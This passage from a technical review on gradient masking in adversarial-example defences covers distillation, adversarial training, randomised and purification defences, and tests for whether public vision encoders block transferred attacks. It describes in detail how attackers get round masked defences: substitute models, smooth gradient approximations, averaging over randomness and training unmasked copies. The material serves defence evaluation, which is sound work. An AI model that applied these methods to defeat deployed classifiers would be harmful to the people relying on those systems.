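$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

This expression uses the raw scores, so a saturated softmax cannot flatten its gradient. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the score for $t$ must lead the others. The attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. On digits, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation was 1.76 for an ordinary network and 2.2 for a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, so distillation made the attack somewhat harder there. But a length of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than 3 brightness levels out of 255.

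On digits, raising the temperature gave no protection against the new attack. In the original experiments, raising it from 1 to 100 had lowered the attack success rate from 91% to 0.5%, but under the new attack the temperature had almost no correlation with the size of the perturbation needed ($-0.05$).

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They crafted perturbations on an ordinary digit classifier and raised $\kappa$ until that classifier was very confident in its wrong answers. At $\kappa = 40$, all the perturbations also fooled the distilled network. $\kappa = 20$ was enough for all of them to transfer between two ordinary networks.

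### Substitute models

An attacker who has neither the weights nor a ready-made surrogate can train one. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using only the labels that the target returned:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train a substitute model on the answers.
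3. Move each input a short way in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for that label, and add the results to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then run FGSM on the substitute and submit the results to the target.

The third step concentrates the queries where the substitute's output changes fastest. After 800 queries, perturbations crafted this way fooled a digit classifier trained through Amazon's online service 96.19% of the time and one trained through Google's 88.94% of the time. The limit on perturbation size was loose, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

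Gradient masking does not stop an attack that uses a substitute model, because the attacker trains the substitute on the target's outputs and can compute usable gradients from it. A defender can hide the directions in which a model is sensitive, but, as Papernot and colleagues put it, "these directions can be discovered by other means". FGSM failed on distilled networks when they computed the gradients from those networks, but worked at all three distillation temperatures they tried when they computed the gradients from a substitute.

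They ran the same comparison on digit classifiers adversarially trained with FGSM:

| Bound used in training | Bound used in attack | Success using the target's own gradient | Success using a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Training with the smaller bound partly masked the gradients, since an attacker without access to the model did better than one with full access. Training with the larger bound stopped both attacks at that bound, so attacks crafted on a substitute model do not defeat every defence. However, all four tests used FGSM, and a multi-step attack might have found weaknesses that FGSM missed.

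### One-step adversarial training

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found the same kind of gradient masking in a much larger model, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, and showed that the model was vulnerable to transfer attacks. An earlier team had adversarially trained it on one-step perturbations. The team concluded that it would resist transfer attacks because it resisted one-step attacks and multi-step perturbations rarely transferred between models. The table gives error rates for perturbations of up to 16/256.

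| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, using the model's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, crafted on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The model looked almost immune to attacks that used its own gradient, but perturbations computed on an undefended model did about three times as much damage. The fourth attack uses half its perturbation budget on a step in a random direction and then computes the gradient from there. It did better than two gradient steps, so a random first step was more effective than following the gradient at the original image. Unlike a distilled network's gradients, this model's had not vanished; they were longer on average than the ordinary model's (0.17 against 0.10) but pointed in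 the wrong direction.

A model trained on one-step perturbations can lower its loss by making them weak instead of resisting them. Ensemble Adversarial Training makes this harder by crafting some of the perturbations on other models whose weights stay fixed. Compared with ordinary one-step training on Inception v3, its best version reduced the highest error rate under attacks from models not used in training from 40.8% to 33.4%, but raised the error rate under the white-box one-step attack from 26.6% to 43.3%. A researcher who tested only the white-box attack would have chosen the ordinary model, which was more vulnerable to transferred attacks.

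The method gave no comparable protection against stronger white-box attacks. A fine-tuner could include the public model among the fixed models and so train against the surrogate an attacker is most likely to use. But an attacker who fine-tuned the public model first would have a different surrogate from the one the fine-tuner trained against.

### The 2018 case study

By 2018, most researchers tested their defences against multi-step attacks, yet many of the defences still relied on masking. Athalye and colleagues examined defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, and seven of these relied on obfuscated gradients. The team circumvented six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the perturbation bounds that the defences' creators had set.

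For shattered gradients, they used a smooth approximation. The attacker runs the defended model normally to get its output, but replaces the component that shatters the gradient with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the component is a cleaning step $g$ that barely changes the image, the simplest replacement for $g(x)$ is $x$ itself, whose derivative is 1. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that rises steadily once the pixel passes the threshold. At a pixel value of 0.57, the true derivative of all ten entries is zero, but five of the ramps have a slope of 1. These gradients are inexact, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

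For random gradients, the remedy is averaging. If the defence applies a random change $t$ to the input before the classifier $f$, then

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))]$$

The attacker can therefore run the model several times, average the gradients and move the input in the direction of the average. Averaging ten runs was enough to reduce accuracy to 0% for a network that randomly switches off neurons. Averaging also reduced accuracy to 0% for a defence that randomly resizes and pads images, even when an attack had to work ten times out of ten to count as successful. The paper that proposed this defence had described an attack over many random choices as computationally "impossible".

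An attacker can get around vanishing gradients with a change of variables. Suppose the defence runs a long loop $g$ that moves an image to the nearest one a generator network can produce, then classifies the result with $f$. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that the loop leaves the image unchanged, meaning $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then search over $z$ using the gradient of $f(h(z))$, without differentiating through the loop.

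| Defence and dataset | Remedy | Accuracy under its creators' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Smooth approximation | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding images, ImageNet | Smooth approximation and averaging | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Averaging | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Smooth approximation | 46% | 9% |

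PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, has vanishing gradients, but Athalye and colleagues broke it with a smooth approximation. Against Defense-GAN, a similar defence tested on digits, the change of variables worked better in theory than in practice. They found misclassified images that the generator could produce. A perfect loop would have left these images unchanged, but the real one altered them. A smooth approximation then succeeded 45% of the time, so they broke this defence only partly. The seventh defence was a detector that failed to notice high-confidence perturbations, though its designers had said they did not intend it as a defence.

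Masking can also make a working defence worse. Adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 0.031. Adding thermometer encoding appeared to raise this to 80%, but the new attack reduced accuracy to 30%. This was lower than with adversarial training alone because the mask had weakened the perturbations used in training.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

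A more recent defence had better evidence in its favour. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan feed a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combine the predictions of several internal layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, subtracts each layer's highest score, then each class's highest score across layers, and takes the third-highest remaining score for each class. Optimising a blank image towards "cat" produced cat-like features, as it had with earlier robust models, and this seemed to show that the gradients were informative.

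In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its published code and attacked it with perturbations bounded by 8/255. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images. From the fourth row on, each attack adds to the one above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
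| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Crafted on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over the model's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Accuracy was 10.9% and 13.6% when an image counted as broken if either this attack or a second one succeeded. The fourth row is especially relevant to a public model. Zhang and colleagues kept the network's weights, replaced CrossMax with an ordinary average, crafted the perturbations on that copy and transferred them to the intact defence. On CIFAR-10, this removed more of the apparent robustness than any other single step.

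The attack in the first version of their report mistakenly measured the bound at each stage from the previous stage's output, so the perturbations could add up. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found perturbations as large as 160/255 and argued that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" against attacks that respect the bound. The corrected accuracy of 11% to 14% is above zero, which supports a weak form of that claim, but most of the original robustness was masking.

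*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on adversarial robustness, lists recent cases in which TRADES training settings caused masking or researchers computed wrong gradients through diffusion-based defences. But some defences that resemble masks do survive adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One compressor, Hyperprior, lost its apparent robustness, while those designed to produce highly realistic images lost only a little. A front end that removes perturbations changes the set $A(x)$, so this result is consistent with the argument against masking.

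### Attacking a masked public model

Someone who downloads a masked public model has the same access as these researchers, including the weights, the code and unlimited runs, so they can apply the three remedies from 2018 directly. The mask can still weaken transfer until the attacker gets around it. In the Inception experiments, one-step perturbations crafted on the ordinary Inception v3 raised the error rate of another classifier, Inception ResNet v2, from 19.6% on clean images to 38.0%. Perturbations crafted on the masked version of Inception v3 raised it to 30.8%. Neither model was fine-tuned from the other. The attacker can restore the lost transfer in several ways.

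The easiest way for an attacker to get around gradient masking is to change the loss. Using differences between raw scores, or dividing the scores by a constant, defeats masks that come from a saturated output, as it did for distillation and for the ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues tested. Changing the loss does not help when the mask is earlier in the network. If the encoder has shattered or misleading gradients, they affect the gradient of every loss computed from its output.

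An attacker who reads internal features bypasses any mask after the layer they read, including a saturated head or a combining rule like CrossMax. Most of the attacks on public encoders described earlier already work this way. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, craft perturbations that disrupt an encoder's features as much as possible. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, target the internal structure of transformers and report damage to classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. Neither group attacked a masked encoder. A mask in the first layers or in a front end would still distort the gradients, so the attacker would have to remove it or use a smooth approximation of it.

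Training an unmasked copy works against a wider range of masks. If a separate component causes the mask, the attacker can replace that component and keep the weights, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. If the mask is spread through the encoder's weights, the attacker can train a new encoder $\hat{f}$ to imitate the public encoder $f$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x \left[ \|\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\|^2 \right]$$

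over unlabelled images, including slightly perturbed ones. The copy sees only outputs, so it does not matter whether the original's gradients are zero, random or misleading. For a random encoder, the copy learns the average output. Papernot and colleagues had to ration their queries and learn from single labels. The holder of a public model gets the whole representation and can run the model as often as necessary without the provider knowing. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) applied a substitute-based attack specifically to defences that obfuscate gradients.

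The main limitation of attacking through a copy is that the copy can match the original encoder on ordinary images and still have different weaknesses, in which case fewer perturbations will transfer. Imitating a large encoder well could also take a lot of computation. No one seems to have published an experiment that copies a masked pretrained encoder and uses the copy to attack models fine-tuned from the original.

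The attacker's last option is to ignore the masked model and craft perturbations on a related one, such as an earlier unmasked release or a model that another organisation trained on similar data. This gets around every kind of mask, because the attacker never computes a gradient on the masked model. It worked against both the distilled networks and the adversarially trained Inception. But the related model has to share weaknesses with the target. *VEAttack* (2025) crafted perturbations on the image encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, two models that answer questions about pictures, and found that these perturbations rarely worked on other models, even at a bound of 16/255. Heavy adaptation had apparently moved the encoders' features far from those of standard encoders. Masking would therefore help a provider most if the encoder is unusual and has no unmasked relatives, and would help little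 if the model is a new version of one that is already public.

### Raising the attacker's cost

The best argument for masking is that security measures are useful if they make attacks harder, even when attacks remain possible. An attacker who has to identify a mask and write new code may choose another target. People with little expertise may be unable to attack at all.

This argument is strongest when the attacker has to query a private model. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that one black-box attack on its malware detector needed an average of 2,847 queries and succeeded only 24.3% of the time. The paper attributes this to real robustness, but an operator can charge for queries or notice thousands of them whatever the reason the attack needs so many.

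*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes the strongest recent case for misdirection. Its method, GCD, alters the scores so that the gradients an attacker estimates from them are consistently wrong, and averaging cannot remove this error as it would random noise. GCD held up better than two earlier defences against the more successful of two adaptive attacks. However, the method is suited to defending against attackers who see only the altered scores, because someone with the weights can read the features before the alteration.

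For a public model, the extra work is also mostly a one-time cost. Let $C$ be the cost of getting around the mask, $c$ the cost of attacking one descendant afterwards and $N$ the number of descendants the attacker goes after. The average cost of an attack is

$$\frac{C}{N} + c$$

and the mask adds only $C/N$. If getting around it cost \$100,000, the addition would be \$100,000 for one target and \$100 each for a thousand. Spread over the 151,448 derivatives of Qwen that Hugging Face counted, it would be 66 cents. No single attack would work on all of them, but the threat models in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* both assume perturbations that work across many tasks and survive fine-tuning. The number of descendants makes a public model attractive to attack, and it also makes the mask cheap to overcome.

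The value of $C$ is probably falling. Zhang and colleagues needed only known techniques to break Ensemble Everything Everywhere. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of published defences, not all of them masks, and asked for working adversarial images. The best agent succeeded 21% of the time on this research code, and the conference version raised the figure to 37% by combining several agents. The combined agents broke 87% of simplified versions of defences written as teaching exercises. Current models are likely to do better than these 2025 results.

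Computing time is an even weaker obstacle. No attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* took more than a few minutes per image. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

Attackers can also share unmasked copies of a public encoder. Once one person has trained and uploaded a copy, $C$ for everyone else is just the effort of downloading it. The provider cannot recall the encoder's weights or repair the private models already fine-tuned from them, so the mask protects those models only until the first unmasked copy appears.

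## How to test whether a defence blocks transfer

Penalising the alignment between two models' input gradients can produce either non-transferable learning or gradient masking. Training can lower the penalty by making the models rely on different features, which removes shared weaknesses, or by making the gradients uninformative, which hides those weaknesses. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.0026 for an image with 150,528 inputs. A public model whose gradients were pure noise would therefore score about as well as the best orthogonal models described earlier.

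The usual transfer test may not distinguish a defence that blocks transfer from one that only masks gradients. The tester crafts perturbations on the public model and counts how many fool a fine-tuned one. A low count may mean that the fine-tuned model lacks the public model's weaknesses, or that masked gradients in the public model led to poor perturbations. The result is ambiguous only if the defence changes the public model. If only the fine-tuned model's gradients are masked, perturbations from the public model still work, and the test shows that the defence has failed.

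Even without masking, orthogonal gradients don't guarantee that a defence blocks transfer. *TRS* points out that two models' decision boundaries can be extremely close while their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested a three-model ensemble trained with the alignment penalty from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, and more than 80% of perturbations still transferred between two of its members. That penalty also requires leaky ReLU units, which keep a small slope for negative values, because the gradients can vanish with ordinary ReLUs.

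### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence masks its gradients, each a result that should not occur if the attacks are working properly. The last column of the table gives the results that *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reported for its defence, which showed none of the signs. The percentages are accuracy under attack.

| Sign | Why it suggests masking | Results without the sign |
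|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck | 76.81% after one step, 44.83% after 40 |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A white-box attacker has everything a black-box attacker has, and the gradients too | 70.13% black-box, 44.83% white-box |
| Unbounded attacks sometimes fail | An attacker who may change every pixel freely can turn the image into something else | 0% |
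| Random search finds perturbations that gradient attacks miss | A useful gradient should be a better guide than chance | Nothing found in 100,000 random tries per image |
| A larger bound does not increase success | The larger bound allows every perturbation that the smaller one did | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% as the bound rises from 8/255 to 64/255 |

The accuracy of the ballot classifier described earlier rose when the attacker's bound grew, which is the last sign. Yang and colleagues suspected masking in ADP, a method that trains the members of an ensemble to disagree about the less likely classes, because it showed the second sign. At a bound of 0.02, an ADP ensemble of eight models kept 4.9% accuracy under white-box attack but only 0.4% under transfer attacks.

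Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a broader checklist of common mistakes in testing defences.

### Square Attack and AutoAttack

Square Attack, the random search included in AutoAttack, is a quick way to look for the second sign. If it does more damage on its own than the gradient attacks do, the gradients are probably masked. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, ran this check on defences that modify a finished model's computation without retraining the whole model. They added each defence to the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the base model:

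- SODEF inserts a module before the final layer that is meant to damp perturbations.
- CAAA shifts each image in the direction that makes the model more confident of its current answer.
- Kulkarni and Weng's own method, CD-IR, switches off neurons that matter little to the predicted class.

The table shows accuracy at a bound of 8/255. RayS is another gradient-free attack, which uses only the model's final label.

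| Defence | AutoAttack | Square Attack | RayS | Best attack crafted on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.50% | 59.23% | 59.94% | 52.50% |
| SODEF | 64.11% | 59.54% | 82.06% | 54.60% |
| CAAA | 75.51% | 78.51% | 60.14% | 52.51% |
| CD-IR | 54.81% | 61.76% | 85.00% | 54.11% |

SODEF shows a sign of gradient masking, because Square Attack lowered its accuracy further than AutoAttack did. The size of the gap means little, because AutoAttack already includes Square Attack and could not have done worse with identical settings and a stable model. With more steps and restarts, AutoAttack reduced SODEF's accuracy to 55.09%.

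CAAA passes the Square Attack check even though its masking is more severe. RayS cut its accuracy to 60.14%, and perturbations crafted on the base model cut it to 52.51%, which is what the base model scores with no defence at all. The whole apparent gain of 23 points came from masking. (The paper's text says that Square Attack exposed CAAA and RayS exposed SODEF, but its figures show the reverse.)

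Gradient-free attacks can fail too. RayS barely lowered CD-IR's accuracy from the 85.11% it achieved on clean images. CD-IR adds random noise, which probably disrupts an attack that has to locate the decision boundary precisely. The attack crafted on the unprotected base model was the most damaging in the table against all three defences.

### A masked defence that passes the checklist

Many researchers came to treat the absence of the five signs as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which masks gradients even though its inventors reported none of the five signs. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or activations, in amounts that the network learns during adversarial training.

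Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without noise in the weights, and attacked them with perturbations bounded by 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to raise accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust. They found the same pattern with all five versions of the noise they tried, and with a pretrained transformer to which they added noise during fine-tuning, which is closer to what a fine-tuner would do.

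The later study relied on the original paper's finding that none of the five signs of gradient masking was present, and did not repeat the full checklist. Its own results agree on the first sign, which is a one-step attack outperforming an iterative one. Accuracy was 71.24% under one-step FGSM and fell further, to 60.60%, under the iterative attack PGD.

The checklist probably missed this mask because it mostly compares attacks with one another. Noise that weakens all gradient attacks about equally leaves their ranking unchanged. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but acknowledge that this would still miss some masks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* argues more generally that a checklist gives no insight into how the loss around an input has changed.

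Zhang and colleagues, who broke Ensemble Everything Everywhere, used two more direct tests. They first plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the input space, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial input and the other at right angles to it. The plot was full of spikes. Fixing the model's random choices removed most of them, which showed that randomness was one cause of the masking.

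The second test, taken from earlier work, checks the attack instead of the defence. The tester replaces the defended network's final layer with one trained so that every input has an adversarial neighbour within the perturbation bound. A sound attack should always succeed on this modified network. The attack from the defence's original evaluation succeeded only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claimed robustness. This test suits public encoders well because fine-tuners also replace the final layer.

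### Which surrogates to use

For the pipeline in which fine-tuners adapt a public model, the tester can look for masking and measure transfer at the same time by attacking through several surrogates. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) explains why one is not enough: the success of a transfer attack depends heavily on how similar the surrogate is to the target. A reasonable test would use four kinds of surrogate:

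1. **The public model as released.** This represents the simplest attacker, who downloads the model and computes gradients on it.
2. **Copies fine-tuned on other data.** These represent an attacker who adapts the public model before attacking. They also reveal masks that ordinary fine-tuning removes, and weaknesses that fine-tuned models share with one another but not with the public model.
3. **An unmasked copy of the public model.** The tester can remove the masking component or train an imitation, as described earlier.
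4. **A copy trained with the same defence.** The tester repeats the whole defence with different random starting values and, where possible, different data. This represents an attacker who has read about the method.

The second kind is a precaution, since the published tests of transfer defences described here did not use it. Arakelyan and colleagues' attacks from one fine-tuned classifier to another show that it is practical.

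The tester should also check that the unmasked copy is a good surrogate by attaching a simple head to the public model and attacking it with perturbations made from the copy. If these fool the public model more often than perturbations made from its own gradients do, the public model is masked. If they rarely fool it, the copy may have different weaknesses, and low transfer from the copy to the fine-tuned models is then only weak evidence that the defence blocks transfer.

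Yang and colleagues' results show how much the fourth kind can matter. They attacked each ensemble through ordinary surrogates and then through surrogates trained with the same defence. The table gives the accuracy of three-model ensembles under attack. GAL is the gradient alignment penalty.

| Defence | Bound | Ordinary surrogates | Surrogates with the same defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 0.03 | 51.0% | 23.8% |
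| GAL | 0.03 | 39.8% | 13.8% |
| ADP | 0.01 | 20.9% | 34.7% |

For DVERGE and GAL, testing with only ordinary surrogates would have overstated accuracy under attack by more than 25 percentage points. For ADP, surrogates with the same defence produced weaker attacks than ordinary ones. This may be because ADP masks gradients, as Yang and colleagues suspected, in which case the ADP surrogates' gradients would be masked too. Using only one kind of surrogate would therefore have overestimated at least one of these defences. Wu and colleagues' pruned models also did much worse once the attacker knew the method.

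### Defended surrogates in a larger study

Fenaux and colleagues provide broader evidence in their November 2025 study of transparency and security. As mentioned earlier, defended surrogates had a slight average advantage against defended targets, but that average includes several attacks that barely worked with any surrogate, and a real attacker would choose the best attack.

| Defended targets | Error without attack | Added by the best attack, ordinary surrogate | Added by the best attack, defended surrogate |
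|---|---|---|---|
| 66 CIFAR-10 models | 12.28% | 4.61 points | 17.19 points |
| 17 ImageNet models | 28.34% | 3.67 points | 8.15 points |

A tester who used only ordinary surrogates would have found about a quarter of the possible damage on CIFAR-10 and less than half on ImageNet. The perturbation bounds were the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so unusually large perturbations do not explain the difference. However, none of the targets were fine-tuned from the surrogates, so the figures do not predict how much a test of fine-tuned models would miss.

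A tester needs several defended surrogates, because the most robust one available may not produce the perturbations that transfer best. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates of varying robustness and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its perturbations transferred.

Fenaux and colleagues' results with the LGV attack support including fine-tuned copies of the defended model in the test. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before crafting perturbations. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it added 89.50 points of error to ordinary targets, nearly as much as the 92.45 points it added from an ordinary surrogate. No other attack added more than 27 points from that robust surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training undoes the surrogate's robust training. If so, an attacker may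 be able to remove a defence from a downloaded model with a little further training, and a test that uses the model only as released would miss this.

### What to report

An average over surrogates can hide a successful attack. Suppose each of four surrogates produces perturbations that fool the target on 20% of images. An attacker who tries all four can fool the target on only 20% of images if the surrogates all succeed on the same ones, but on 80% if no two succeed on the same image. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by making 30 perturbed versions of every image, using three surrogates, five attack runs and two losses. They counted the target as correct on an image only if it classified all 30 versions correctly.

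This worst case is stricter than a test in which the attacker gets one attempt and does not know which version will work. A useful report would therefore give both the worst case for each image and the success rate of the best single pair of surrogate and attack.

The report also needs the target's accuracy on clean images. If the transfer rate counts every error on perturbed images, a less accurate model looks more vulnerable than it is. The GAL ensemble of three models, for example, scored 88.3% on clean images, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary ensemble. *TRS* avoids this bias by counting only images that both the surrogate and the target classify correctly before the attack. But it also requires the perturbation to fool both models, so masking the surrogate lowers the measured rate even if the target is unchanged. Reporting how often the perturbations fool the surrogate would reveal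 this effect.

An undefended baseline shows whether there was much transfer to prevent. The tester fine-tunes an ordinary public model with the same data and method, then attacks it in the same way. Without this baseline, a defence could get credit for transfer that would have been low anyway, as it was for some attacks on photographed house numbers. The tester should run the comparison separately for full fine-tuning, LoRA and a frozen encoder, since these preserve different amounts of the public model.

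Attack code can also contain errors. In the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, an error let perturbations exceed the bound. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the perturbed images and using a separate program to check them against the original defence and data.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A provider trains a new public encoder with a penalty on gradient alignment. Perturbations crafted on the provider's old, undefended encoder fooled models fine-tuned from it on 80% of test images. With the new encoder, the rate is 15%, and accuracy on clean images has not changed. On these figures alone, the defence seems to have stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

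The provider then trains an unmasked copy of the new encoder and uses it to craft perturbations, which fool the same fine-tuned models on 70% of images. Those models must therefore still have most of their weaknesses, which attacks using the new encoder's gradients failed to find. Masking accounts for 55 points of the 65-point fall, and at most 10 points could be real protection.

Even those 10 points are doubtful, because an imperfect copy is a weaker surrogate. To measure this effect, the provider copies the old encoder in the same way. If transfer from that copy is 72% instead of 80%, copying alone lowers transfer by 8 points, and the new encoder's protection accounts for only about 2. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 72% is also about 2 points, so the provider would have no good evidence of any protection.

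If perturbations from the unmasked copy had also succeeded 15% of the time, and had reliably fooled the new encoder itself, that would suggest the fine-tuned models lack the public encoder's weaknesses. The provider would still have to test perturbations from the copies fine-tuned on other data. If those succeeded 60% of the time, the fine-tuned models would share weaknesses with one another, and an attacker could find those weaknesses by fine-tuning the public encoder.
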